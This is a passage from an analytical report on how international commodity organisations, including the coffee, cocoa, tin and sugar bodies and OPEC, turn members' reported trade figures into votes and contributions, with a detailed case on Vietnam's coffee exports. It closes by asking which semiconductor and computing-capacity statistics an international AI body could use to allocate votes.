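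The charge was levied on each tonne, whereas an export stamp rationed a quota. Anyone who certified an imaginary cargo would therefore have had to pay for it. The charge also strengthened the incentive to hide real cargoes, since smuggled cocoa escaped both the charge and any national export tax. The Community's rule lapsed in November 1976.

Producing countries export cocoa as beans, paste, butter, cake and powder. The Official Journal of the European Communities' *Economic and control rules of the International Cocoa Agreement 1980* (1981) therefore converted the products into their equivalent weight in beans, multiplying the weight of butter by 1.33, cake and powder by 1.18, and paste by 1.25.

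The factors for butter and cake look odd until one adds them up. A tonne of beans yields about 0.8 tonnes of paste. A press separates this into roughly 0.37 tonnes of butter and 0.43 tonnes of cake. Then:

(1.33 × 0.37) + (1.18 × 0.43) ≈ 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.00

Butter and cake from the same tonne of beans thus count as one tonne between them, wherever each goes, so a country that exports the butter and keeps the cake gets credit for only about half of its beans. That is a reasonable measure of what the country supplies to the world market, but not of its harvest.

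The 1980 rules defined cocoa products as those made exclusively from cocoa beans, plus any others that the council chose to add. Chocolate contains sugar, so the beans an exporter used to make chocolate at home would not have counted in its export record unless the council added chocolate to the definition.

The cocoa agreement of 2010 has neither a levy nor a buffer stock. Its original text gives each exporting member five basic votes and distributes the rest in proportion to average cocoa exports over the latest three cocoa years for which the International Cocoa Organization has published figures in its quarterly bulletin. A cocoa year runs from October to September, so the main West African harvest falls within one year. Exports are net exports of beans plus net exports of products in bean equivalent, so a country that grinds imported beans earns no votes for them.

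In June 2026 the EU published the *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as Amended, 2022* (2026) in its Official Journal as the text in force. A United Nations conference in Geneva had already concluded a new treaty that February, UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026).

### Sugar: a list that went out of date

The International Sugar Organization's *ISA Agreement* defines a simple majority as more than half of the votes of the members present and voting, cast by at least half of those members. It does not require separate majorities of exporters and importers.

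The organisation measures what it calls the free market by adding up all countries' net imports, excluding those under special arrangements. Much of the world's sugar once moved under such arrangements, including Cuba's sales to the Soviet Union, at prices and in quantities that governments had agreed. Using net imports also excludes sugar that refineries import raw and export white. The definition of sugar covers syrups and edible molasses but excludes some crude sugars and final molasses, the residue from which a factory can extract no more sugar.

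For votes and contributions, however, the governments that concluded the 1992 sugar agreement wrote each member's allocation into an annex. This saved the secretariat a yearly argument about data, but the allocations stayed fixed as the market changed. The European Union, once a very large exporter, cut its sugar exports sharply after reforming its subsidies in 2006, yet its contribution still reflected its old position. In 2017 its governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate a change, arguing that the Union's contribution no longer matched its weight in the sugar market, and the members have since amended the agreement. The dispute was about how long an agreed figure should last, not about the accuracy of customs returns.

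### When a member sends nothing

A council cannot leave a gap in the table, because the votes of every other member on that side depend on the total.

If a member failed to supply all its production figures for a 12-month period, the tin council averaged the months it had and multiplied by 12. Suppose a country's mines produced 1,000 tonnes a month from January to September, and a strike then closed them until the end of the year. A complete return would show 9,000 tonnes. If the government sent only the first nine months, the formula would give 12,000, a third too much. The country could have asked the council to treat the strike as an exceptional circumstance, but that required two-thirds of the votes cast on each side, while leaving out the last three months required no vote. The formula gave no result for a member that sent no figures.

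The cocoa organisation uses the latest published years, so it can still calculate votes when recent data are late. Its secretariat fills gaps in the published series with its own estimates. If the basis for the votes still fails, the council may choose a different one. This is more flexible than the tin formula and leaves more room for bargaining.

In the wheat council, guarantees fixed the votes in advance, so missing reports did not affect the vote count. An exporter that failed to report a sale hurt only itself, because the council would consider its guarantee unfilled and could still require it to sell the wheat.

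All these methods assume that silence is an administrative failure. None works well against a government that reports on time and reports falsely.

### OPEC's outside estimates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) does not weight votes by trade. Each full member has one vote, and ministers must agree unanimously on everything except procedure. But OPEC sets production limits for its members, so it has to know how much each one produces, and since the 1980s it has had good reason to doubt the figures they report.

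An OPEC member that exceeded its limit could hide this by understating its output. In 1985 OPEC hired a Dutch accounting firm to audit production and sales, but some governments would not let the auditors see what they needed. OPEC came to rely on outside estimates, which it calls secondary sources, from trade publications, consultancies and, formerly, government agencies.

Each source estimates every member's crude oil output each month. It may add up tanker loadings, deliveries to domestic refineries, oil burned in power stations and changes in storage, then check the result with industry contacts. OPEC's secretariat averages the estimates and publishes the averages in its monthly market report, in a separate table from the members' own figures, which it calls direct communication. Ministers use the averages to judge whether a country has kept to its limit.

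The method suits oil because most exports leave from a few terminals in large ships that trackers can follow by satellite. Coffee carried across a land border by lorry would be much harder to count.

Iraq raised the best-known objection in 2016, when OPEC was planning its first cut in eight years. Countries were to cut from their October output, so a higher starting figure meant a higher limit. Iraq reported about 4.8 million barrels a day, while the secondary sources put its output at 4.561 million. Iraqi officials complained that these sources were undercounting their fields, but Iraq accepted the lower figure and a cut of 210,000 barrels a day. The same percentage cut from Iraq's own figure would have set its limit at roughly what the secondary sources thought it was already producing.

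Members therefore have reason to overstate their figures when ministers set their limits and to understate them when ministers check whether they have complied. Coffee exporters' incentives changed in a similar way when their export figures came to be used mainly for votes instead of quotas.

Angola's dispute ended differently. In 2023 OPEC and its allies (OPEC+) asked three consultancies to assess what Angola, Nigeria and Congo could produce. Based on their assessments, ministers set Angola's limit for 2024 at 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola wanted 1.18 million and rejected the decision. It announced in December that it was leaving OPEC, and its membership ended on 1 January 2024.

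Iraq's later difficulties have been over whose oil it is. Production in the Kurdistan region counts toward Iraq's total, although the federal government has often had no control over it. Members with large amounts of condensate, a very light oil that the limits exclude, can also dispute their figures, because reclassifying a field's output from crude to condensate lowers the total that counts. Nigeria has argued for reclassifying its Agbami field this way.

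OPEC+ also chooses the outside sources whose estimates it uses. In March 2022 it dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents mainly oil-importing countries, and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. From February 2025 it replaced Rystad and the United States government's Energy Information Administration with Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Both changes may have had sound technical reasons, but a source that expects to be dropped if it displeases the ministers is less independent than it appears. Averaging the estimates limits the harm that one source can do, and the firms have other customers who would notice a bad estimate.

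In November 2025 the ministers approved a mechanism for assessing each country's maximum sustainable capacity, to be used as the reference for 2027 production baselines. This shifts the argument from what a country produces to what it could produce, which tanker tracking cannot measure.

| Body | Main witness | Unit | Check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin council, 1982 | Producing government; for exports, the customs service, mining department or carrier | Tonnes of tin in mined concentrates; tonnes of metal consumed | Stock statements, and weighing for tax or royalty | A partial return could raise a member's figure; export control froze the shares |
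| Wheat council, 1949 | Governments, through their guarantees | Tonnes promised per crop year | Buyer and seller could each object to an entry | Votes reflected a bargain, not total trade |
| Rubber council, 1995 | Member governments | Tonnes of net exports or net imports | Information from other organisations; half-yearly estimates | Needs good records of both exports and imports |
| Cocoa organisation | Member governments and the secretariat | Net exports in tonnes of bean equivalent | Formerly certificates at import; now the published statistics | Smuggled beans count for the wrong country |
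| Sugar organisation, 1992 | Governments, through the annexed list | Votes fixed by agreement | Renegotiation | The list aged while the trade changed |
| OPEC | Outside firms | Barrels of crude a day | Average of several estimates, set beside members' own figures | The members choose the firms |

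## How the coffee organization now turns export returns into votes

The International Coffee Organization still starts from its members' own documents and uses other sources when those documents are late, missing or doubtful. In 2024/25 fewer than half of its exporting members sent it any data. OPEC, by contrast, relies on outside firms because it stopped trusting its members' figures.

### From certificates to the vote basis table

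Every coffee export still needs a certificate of origin and, as under the quotas, an identification mark unique to its parcel. The International Coffee Organization's *Rule 3 of the Rules of Statistics* reminded exporting members of these requirements after the secretariat heard of a shipment with no mark on the bags or the container. The secretariat has no staff in the ports, so it depended on someone else to notice the missing mark.

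Each month the exporting member sends the organisation in London a list of the certificates it has issued, due within 15 days, and a report of its total exports. The organisation can compare the two and audit the documents behind them. If the certificates add up to 900,000 bags and the report gives a million, either 100,000 bags left without certificates or one of the totals is wrong. The check is weaker than it was under the quotas, when a foreign customs officer sent the original certificate to London, because both documents now come from the exporting side.

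The next step is to convert everything to green bean equivalent. Suppose a member exports 60,000 tonnes of green coffee, 600 tonnes of roasted and 3,000 tonnes of soluble:

60,000 + (600 × 1.19) + (3,000 × 2.6) = 68,514 tonnes, or 1,141,900 bags

Without the factors, the total would be 1,060,000 bags. The factors matter more now because soluble coffee grew from 7.8% of producing countries' exports in 2010 to 12.6% in 2025, according to the International Coffee Organization. The council confirmed the factors in 2016 and 2019. In May 2026 the secretariat proposed a new review, with a survey later that year and a council decision in March 2027.

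The organisation's staff may replace a member's figures with other official data when the member does not report fully. They also compare members' figures with other official data from the same country and with UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, and review the results with the coffee industry.

Each summer the secretariat enters the results in the vote basis table, which has a row for each member, a column for each of the four calendar years and a column for the average. Members had 38 days to object in 2021, 28 days in 2022, 20 days in 2024 and 40 days in 2025. On 11 September 2023 the secretariat issued a revised table with new data for two unnamed members. After the objection period, the secretariat computes the votes, and the council approves them for the coffee year.

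Figures for past years can change from one table to the next. Brazil's exports for 2021 were 39.5 million bags in the International Coffee Organization's July 2022 table and 41.1 million in the table a year later, a difference of about two votes. Cameroon's exports for 2023 went from 119,200 bags in the 2024 table to 224,319 in the 2025 table. The tables include no reasons for these changes and do not show whether a row comes from certificates, customs or an estimate, so a change of source is hard to spot.

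### How many members report

The organisation scores its members on their reporting. In each category of information, a member earns one point for sending the data and another for sending them on time, and the secretariat halves the sum. It then averages the results over the year and across the categories. Exporting members report in eleven categories, including exports, certificates of origin, stocks, retail prices and the area planted with coffee, while importing members report in five.

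International Coffee Organization's *Report on compliance with the provision of statistical data* (2025) covers data received between August 2024 and August 2025:

| Measure | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all exporting members | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average score, exporting members that sent data | 70% | 63.1% |
| Exporting members that sent data | 17 | 19 |
| Exporting members' score for certificates of origin | 35.5% | 36.3% |
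| Average score, importing members | 68% | 68% |
| Importing members' score for imports | 94% | 97% |

The exporters' average is low mainly because 23 of the 42 sent no data. It fell even though two more members reported, because the new reporters and some regular ones sent data late or left out categories.

The overall score is a poor guide to the quality of the vote count. Retail prices, on which exporters averaged 7.7%, weigh as much in the score as exports do. Each country also counts equally, so a failure to report by Zimbabwe lowers the average as much as one by Brazil. The averages do not show whether the 23 members that did not report account for very little coffee or a good deal of it.

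The score also ignores accuracy. A government that invented its export figures and sent them on time every month would score 100%. The secretariat found significantly incoherent data from five of the 19 reporting exporters, so 14 members' own returns passed even that loose test. It acknowledged that the method does not measure quality and suggested that the organisation may need to reconsider it. It also noted that the method treats all late returns alike, however short the delay, and that the rules ask for information that some members no longer collect or prefer to keep private.

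Importing members report their trade almost completely. The report counts 34 of them, so it must be counting each EU country separately. Because these returns give the origin of the coffee, the organisation has a second count of most exporters' sales to members. Article 12 does not use this count to compute exporters' votes, but a statistician could use it to check a doubtful export figure.

### What happens when figures disagree

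Until October 2022 the organisation had no clear procedure for dealing with large discrepancies. In the year before, three members had questioned its data and settled the matter with the statistics staff. In other cases, nobody could find the reason for the difference. The council then approved a procedure, set out in International Coffee Organization's *Procedure for Addressing Significant Discrepancies in Exports/Imports data* (2022):

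1. A member or the statistics staff identifies a "critical size discrepancy", measured in bags or as a share of the member's trade.
2. The staff work with the member to find the cause and correct it, with training if necessary.
3. If that fails, the two sides agree on an independent expert, who may come from a United Nations body, another statistical authority or a member with the right expertise. A three-way arbitration then has four months to resolve the discrepancy and recommend how to avoid another.

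This procedure is better than a table that stands unless someone objects, because an outside expert may eventually look at the figures. But it sets no threshold for a critical discrepancy, so the staff and the member can disagree about whether one exists. A member that prefers the disputed figure can also delay the review by rejecting each proposed expert.

If a member objects in August and the arbitration takes its full four months, the council will distribute the year's votes before the dispute is settled. The procedure does not specify which figure counts in the meantime, or whether the secretariat must recalculate votes and contributions afterwards.

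### The votes for 2025/26

For 2025/26 the 42 exporting members had 790 votes to share by trade. Brazil's average of 42,657,806 bags was 40.53% of the exporters' total, and Vietnam's 11,143,974 bags were 10.59%. Their votes were therefore:

Brazil: 5 + (790 × 0.4053) = 5 + 320 = 325

Vietnam: 5 + (790 × 0.1059) = 5 + 84 = 89

The secretariat rounded each member's share separately, and the column adds up to 998, so two votes went to nobody.

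A second calculation left out 14 members in persistent arrears, whose membership the council had temporarily suspended. They were Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana, Liberia, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Venezuela, Yemen, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Together they accounted for only 1.3% of exports, but they had 79 votes, 70 of them basic. Without them, basic votes fell to 140 and proportional votes rose to 860:

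| Exporting member | Votes with 42 exporters | Votes with 28 exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 325 | 358 |
| Colombia | 94 | 103 |
| Vietnam | 89 | 97 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 62 |
| India | 55 | 60 |
| Tanzania | 12 | 0 |
| Gabon | 5 | 5 |

Gabon kept its five votes although its recorded exports for all four years were zero.

Brazil gained 33 votes because other countries were excluded for not paying their subscriptions. To gain as many through false returns, it would have had to report nearly eight million nonexistent bags a year for four years, because those bags would also raise the exporters' total. The exclusion also allowed Colombia, Vietnam, Indonesia and India to block a decision without Brazil. They had 322 votes among the 28 remaining exporters, but would have had 295 among all 42, just too few to block.

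The organisation also suspends the voting rights of members with newer debts if they have not paid in full within six months of the due date, though the executive director may overlook a shortfall of up to £1,000 or 5% of the contribution, whichever is larger. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) lists Russia and Tunisia with no votes for the March session. Japan's total rose from 99 to 139 and the United Kingdom's from 71 to 100, although no trade figure had changed. The EU stayed at its ceiling of 666.

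### What a vote costs

The same document lists what members still owed for 2025/26. Gabon owed £6,080 for five votes, Kenya £13,376 for 11 and India £72,960 for 60, so each vote cost £1,216. At that price, the 2,000 votes would bring in about £2.43 million.

India's bill is based on 60 votes, the number it held after the 14 members were excluded, instead of the 55 it had among all 42 exporters. The 14 owe money from earlier years but have no new charge for 2025/26. The remaining exporters therefore took over the excluded members' share of the budget along with their votes, and India's share of that extra amount came to £6,080.

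A member that inflated one year's exports by 530,000 bags would gain a vote for four years and pay about £4,900 for it. That is a negligible sum for a government, but governments do not always pay the contribution from their own budgets. In Vietnam, coffee exporters pay it.

### Vietnam's two sets of figures

The organisation gave Vietnam 202 votes for the coffee year 2020/21, and at £942 a vote its contribution was £190,284. The Vietnam Coffee-Cocoa Association (Vicofa) objected to the export figures used to calculate this sum. Vietnam lost its voting rights because it was in arrears. The International Coffee Organization's *Restoration of Voting Rights of Viet Nam* (2021) includes the two letters Vicofa sent in September and October 2021.

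Vicofa wanted the organisation to count certificates of origin instead of customs data. Only the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry issues these certificates in Vietnam. Vicofa calculated that, by the chamber's count, the country should have had 180 votes and a bill of £169,394. It reached the amount of the bill by multiplying £942 by 179.82 votes, although the agreement does not allow fractional votes. The secretariat's paper gives the amount as £169,304.

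The letters and the organisation's later tables give these exports, in bags:

| Year | Organisation's figure in 2020 or 2021 | Chamber of Commerce certificates | Organisation's figure in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 29,721,290 | 27,241,019 | Not in the table |
| 2017 | 25,092,159 | 21,945,333 | Not in the table |
| 2018 | 31,385,066 | 27,834,326 | 27,834,326 |
| 2019 | 27,400,162 | 20,667,152 | 20,469,113 |
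| 2020 | 25,350,000 | Not in the letters | 12,537,527 |

The July 2022 figure for Vietnam's exports in 2018 matches the certificates exactly, and the figure for 2019 is within 1% of them. The organisation had almost certainly replaced its earlier source with certificates. This change halved Vietnam's recorded exports for 2020. The earlier figure of exactly 25,350,000 bags looks like an estimate, but an estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

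This was the second change of source. In 2019 the organisation put Vietnam's 2018 exports at 28.0 million bags, close to the total from certificates of origin, and a year later it raised the figure to 31.4 million. Vicofa admitted that the chamber had sent its data late because the chamber was upgrading its statistical system. The secretariat may have used customs figures in the meantime, as its rules allow.

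### Whether transit coffee explains the gap

According to Vicofa, one reason for the difference is that coffee from Laos and China passes through Vietnam every year as temporary imports and re-exports. Customs counts this coffee, but the chamber does not certify it as Vietnamese. If this is right, certificates are the better basis for votes, because Vietnam should not gain influence from coffee grown in other countries.

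The amounts are much harder to accept. The gap between the two series was 2.5 million bags in 2016, 3.1 million in 2017, 3.6 million in 2018 and 6.7 million in 2019. In 2020 it was 12.8 million, more than the 12.5 million that Colombia exported that year. If transit trade explained the gap, it would have had to grow fivefold in four years, while Vietnam's total exports fell according to the earlier figures.

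The monthly certificate figures in Vicofa's letter also suggest another cause. Certificates covered 9% less coffee in the first half of 2019 than in the first half of 2018, and 44% less in the second half than a year earlier. Transit coffee cannot explain this fall, because the chamber never certified it. The organisation's earlier series fell by only 13% over the whole of 2019.

Some Vietnamese coffee probably left without a certificate, or with one that the chamber failed to count. Importing countries do not have to ask for certificates, so an exporter could still sell coffee without one. The letters do not explain the drop in 2019.

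Even the certificate total for 2018 depends partly on the customs office. The chamber lost its data for June to September during the software upgrade and worked with customs to confirm the figures for those months, which come to about 564,000 tonnes, a third of the year's total.

Vicofa's annual totals may also be too low. They add the weights of green, roasted and soluble coffee and divide by 60 kilograms. If these are actual weights, as the heading "Volume in kg" suggests, nobody applied the conversion factors of 1.19 for roasted coffee and 2.6 for soluble. For 2019 the factors would have added about 590,000 bags, enough for one more vote. The organisation's figure for 2018 is Vicofa's total unchanged, so it is probably too low as well.

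### What the documents show about the reason

Vicofa said it wanted the lower figure because it had already collected that year's fees from exporters based on the certificates and could not ask them for more. It described the disputed £20,980 as small for the organisation but heavy for companies during the pandemic and a long slump in coffee prices. In its second letter, Vicofa added that it was consulting exporters about extending the 2007 agreement, and that the organisation would benefit from Vietnam's large contributions if the exporters agreed.

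The secretariat prepared a draft resolution for the council's February 2022 session. It would have waived the £20,980 without deciding which export figures were right, restored Vietnam's votes as long as the country paid the rest, and ruled out treating the waiver as a precedent.

The July 2022 table introduced the lower figures without explanation. The change came only months after Vicofa's request and gave the kind of figures Vicofa had asked for, so a connection is likely. However, the letters concerned the bill for an earlier year, and the secretariat may have had its own statistical reasons. The council approved the discrepancy procedure three months later. The vote basis tables of 2023, 2024 and 2025 kept the lower series, with no note of a dispute.

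Applying the formula to all 42 exporters in each table shows the effect on Vietnam's votes:

| Vote basis table | Reference period | Vietnam's average exports (bags) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2017–2020 | 27,306,847 | 181 |
| July 2022 | 2018–2021 | 18,145,217 | 135 |
| September 2023 | 2019–2022 | 15,411,164 | 117 |
| August 2024 | 2020–2023 | 12,242,050 | 98 |
| July 2025 | 2021–2024 | 11,143,974 | 89 |

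The decline took several years because the four-year average dropped the old figures one at a time. Uganda's departure removed a large exporter from the 2022 table, which slightly raised every other country's share and hid a little of the decline.

### Votes on the customs figures

The 2025 vote basis table puts Vietnam's 2024 exports at 8,145,225 bags, while press reports of Vietnamese customs data give about 1.32 million tonnes, or 22 million bags. The organisation's own market reports are also hard to reconcile with the table. According to Qahwa World's *International Coffee Organization Releases Coffee Market Report for May 2026* (2026), Vietnam exported 3.41 million bags in April 2026 alone, 42% of the table's total for all of 2024. The organisation seems to use different data series for its market reports and for computing votes.

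The effect on votes can be estimated by setting Vietnam's figure at 22 million bags for each year from 2021 to 2024 and leaving every other member's figure unchanged. That figure is probably cautious, since the organisation's earlier series for 2016 to 2020 never fell below 25 million.

| | Present figures | Vietnam at 22 million bags |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 42 exporters | 325 | 295 |
| Vietnam, 42 exporters | 89 | 155 |
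| Brazil, 28 exporters | 358 | 325 |
| Vietnam, 28 exporters | 97 | 170 |

Customs returns count a tonne of soluble coffee as one tonne, but the vote basis table counts it as 2.6 tonnes of green bean equivalent, so each 1% of the tonnage that was soluble would add 1.6% to Vietnam's total. Excluding transit coffee would lower the total. Subtracting 3.55 million bags, the whole gap between the two series in 2018, would give Vietnam 134 votes and Brazil 304 among the 42 exporters.

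That adjustment matters because a member needs more than 300 votes to block a decision alone. If all 42 exporters could vote, Brazil would lose its veto with Vietnam's exports counted as 22 million bags and narrowly keep it with them counted as 18.45 million. With the 14 suspended members excluded, Brazil has a veto at either figure.

If the customs figure were used, Vietnam's contribution for 2025/26 would be £206,720 instead of £117,952. The other exporters currently pay the difference of £88,768, and Brazil pays about £40,000 of it in return for 33 extra votes. Vietnam has less influence but pays less. Any of the other exporters could question the current figure under the 2022 procedure, which lets members challenge data other than their own. But a successful challenger would lose votes, so only a member that cared more about reducing its contribution than about keeping those votes would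 gain.

### What the 2022 agreement would change

The 2022 agreement is not in force, so none of its rules affected the votes for 2025/26. STiR's *Honduras and Vietnam Sign the International Coffee Agreement* reports that both countries have signed it. But the International Coffee Organization's *Background information on the WGEF mandate and the documents to be drafted* (2026), a paper for the working group preparing the new treaty, says that as of May 2026 nobody had drafted the method for calculating votes and contributions or the revised conversion factors.

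Certificates would remain under the treaty text that the International Coffee Organization issued in July 2022, which describes them as important sources of statistical information and makes exporting members responsible for issuing them properly. The reference period would still be four calendar years.

Contributions would be based on total trade instead of votes, with volume and value weighted equally. A lower export figure would still reduce a member's contribution. The 0.25% minimum would be £6,080 on the present budget, exactly what five basic votes cost now, so the smallest members would pay about the same. Some larger exporters that are developing countries would pay significantly more, and the council has asked the executive director for options to phase in the increase.

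Votes would also help decide whether the council has a quorum. The new text requires more than half the members of each category, holding at least two-thirds of that category's votes. On the votes of March 2026, the exporters without Brazil would have 642, which is too few. If Vietnam were counted at 22 million bags, they would have 675, which is enough. These totals would be different under the new treaty, because half the proportional votes would depend on value.

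Counting export value would create a new difficulty for members whose volumes come from certificates. The quota-era forms recorded weight but not price, and the monthly figures in Vicofa's letter contain only weights, so the value of Vietnam's exports would probably have to come from customs. If the secretariat combined a customs value for 2024 with the certificate volume, Vietnamese coffee would appear to cost 2.7 times as much per bag as it did. Vietnam would receive its full share of the votes based on value, but its votes based on volume would reflect little more than a third of the bags it shipped.

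## Which chip statistics could support voting shares

No published proposal for an international AI body appears to divide votes by chips or computing power, so none specifies what evidence it would use. Chips are an obvious basis for votes because the largest AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few countries can make. Belfield (2025) builds a plan for international regulation on this fact in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, arguing that governments could concentrate on five to ten large companies because their infrastructure is expensive and easy to see and their chips come through concentrated supply chains. To base votes on chips, an AI body would need a figure for each member that the other members accept, as the coffee organisation does.

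### How proposals for AI bodies allocate votes

The closest proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research institute. It outlines a treaty body to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Each member's votes would depend on its equity, or share of the project's capital. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and other buyers could take the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

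Chips affect only the choice of founders. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the chip supply chain depends on them. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. A formula that counted chip production would give Taiwan a large vote, which would make China less likely to join.

Votes based on equity would also be easy to verify, because the body would know from its own accounts who had paid. A member could gain votes only by taking on a real cost, as with the wheat guarantees of 1949.

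Other proposals allocate votes differently. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, a draft treaty to restrict advanced AI, a council would decide by a majority of members present and voting, and members would fund it on a scale derived from the United Nations' own. Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes weighting votes by population and GDP at first.

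Proposals that measure computing power mostly use it to decide whom to regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes plans that set a threshold for the computation used in training and regulate any AI above it. Applying a threshold only requires knowing whether a project exceeds it, whereas a voting formula needs a total for every member, measured on the same scale.

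*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a treaty that would come closer to producing such a total. Countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate it, and those responsible for large computations would report them to an international agency. The agency would use the reports to enforce limits, but could also add them up by country. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it surveys depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet work well enough for the purpose.

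The nearest existing precedent is the European Union's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs supercomputers. Its 2021 statutes give the Union half the votes. When the board chooses a supplier for a supercomputer or decides whether to sell one, the participating states share the other half in proportion to what each has contributed to that machine. Contributions in kind, such as running costs, count only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. The coffee organisation, by contrast, accepts figures unless someone objects.

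Chip statistics could also determine what members pay without affecting their votes. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, notes that the International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. He suggests that an AI body might separate payments from votes, as the physics laboratory CERN does by giving each member one vote. If payments depended on computing power and votes did not, every government would have a reason to underreport its computing power.

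### What the existing series count

Five kinds of statistics could supply a national share of the chip industry:

| Series and collector | Unit, and what it counts | Confidentiality | Revisions | Check by another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs exports; national customs services | Mainly value, by tariff code | Offices may hide figures that reveal one firm's trade | Corrections to past months and years | Yes, against its own import records |
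| Chip sales; World Semiconductor Trade Statistics | Dollars and numbers of chips, by the customer's region | Each firm's return is secret | Corrections to recent months | Only the total, against company accounts |
| Wafer capacity; SEMI | Wafers a month that each plant could process | Available to subscribers | Every quarter | Partly, because plants are easy to see |
| Value added; OECD | Dollars, by country and industry | Public tables built partly on unpublished national data | A recalculated series with each edition | The arithmetic, but not the inputs |
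| AI computing capacity; Epoch AI and others | Equivalents of one Nvidia chip, by owner or location | Public estimates of figures that companies often keep secret | Frequent updates | The method, but not the number of chips |

**Customs exports.** Nearly every customs service uses the Harmonized System, a common list of tariff codes. Chips come under code 8542, chipmaking machines under 8486, and computers, including servers, under 8471. These codes are too broad for a vote about AI. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that they cannot separate AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, from ordinary processors and PCs. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two narrower codes as rough substitutes, one for processors and one for certain computing machines. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first and $35 billion under the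 second, but the second figure omits many complete servers, which enter under a neighbouring code.

Customs services also count the same chip several times. Suppose a processor leaves Taiwan unpackaged for Malaysia, returns as a finished chip and leaves again inside a server. It then appears three times in world exports and twice in Taiwan's. Subtracting imports from exports, as the rubber council did, would remove most of the repetition if both records were accurate.

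Exports of chipmaking machines measure how much other countries depend on a member for their future factories. Voting shares based on these exports would give great weight to the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. If a machine's first owner resold it abroad, it would count as an export again.

Customs data has the advantage that two governments record each shipment. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This mirror gap of +533% is far larger than any in Vietnam's trade. Epoch AI considers it consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

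Smuggling is a plausible explanation for the gap, because American export controls give smugglers a reason to deceive officials outside China but little reason to deceive Chinese customs. The gap could also have an innocent cause, if the servers went through a third country such as Singapore. Smugglers might well use the same route, so the gap doesn't show which explanation is right. The gap might not affect Malaysia's votes under a coffee-style formula, which counts exports to all destinations.

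World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an organisation of chipmakers, collects its members' sales figures in confidence and publishes totals by type of chip and by region. It counts each sale in the region where the customer bought the chip, so a chip from Texas bought by a Chinese phone factory adds to Asia's total. Trade associations instead calculate national shares by where each company has its headquarters.

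Chip sales statistics sorted by company headquarters leave out foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, because the designer's selling price already includes the cost of manufacture. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its sales add nothing to Taiwan's share. A government could check the total against listed companies' published accounts but could not see the firms' returns, so a council that used the statistics would have to trust the firms and their association.

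**Wafer capacity.** A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. SEMI, the trade association of companies that supply chipmakers, lists 1,612 factories and production lines in its *World Fab Forecast* (2026). A council would have to leave out the roughly 150 that have not begun volume production. SEMI compiles the list from company filings, investment plans and industry sources, and fills the gaps with what it calls "best-educated estimates". A government can check whether a factory exists by satellite or by sending a diplomat. It is harder to tell how many wafers a factory could process, and capacity includes idle lines.

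SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026), a companion database, records both the country and the owner of each factory. South Korean companies run large memory-chip factories in China, so the totals for both countries depend on whether factories are counted by location or by ownership.

A non-member pays $11,100 for a one-user subscription to the forecast, a small sum for a government. The larger obstacle is the licence, which requires extra payment when more than one person uses the data. The coffee organisation sends its vote basis table to every member, and a chip council would need SEMI's permission to share the forecast data in the same way.

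**Value added.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates how much of a product's value each country contributes, using input-output tables that show what each industry buys from every other. In principle, these estimates divide a chip's value between the country that designed it and the country that made it.

The OECD's tables group chips with other computer, electronic and optical products, so the figure for chips also includes phones and hospital scanners. The work of a firm that designs chips but owns no factory may instead be counted in a service industry. The tables appear years after the trade they describe, and each edition can revise the figures for earlier years. Epoch AI has used input-output tables to trace chips and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Researchers can therefore adapt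 the method to chips, but the result depends on the model, and two governments could defend different models.

### Who has the computing power

Computing capacity is the closest of the five measures to what an AI body would govern, and its figures are the least settled. China's share is about 15%, 10% or 5%, depending on the method:

| Method | United States | China | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
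| Known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% | Many systems are missing |
| Customs and production data since 2022 | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China | Inherits the faults of customs records |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips |

The shares by location come from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which also gives the European Union 5%. It uses the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing systems. The *Blueprint*'s chart shows about 1.39 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 in October 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

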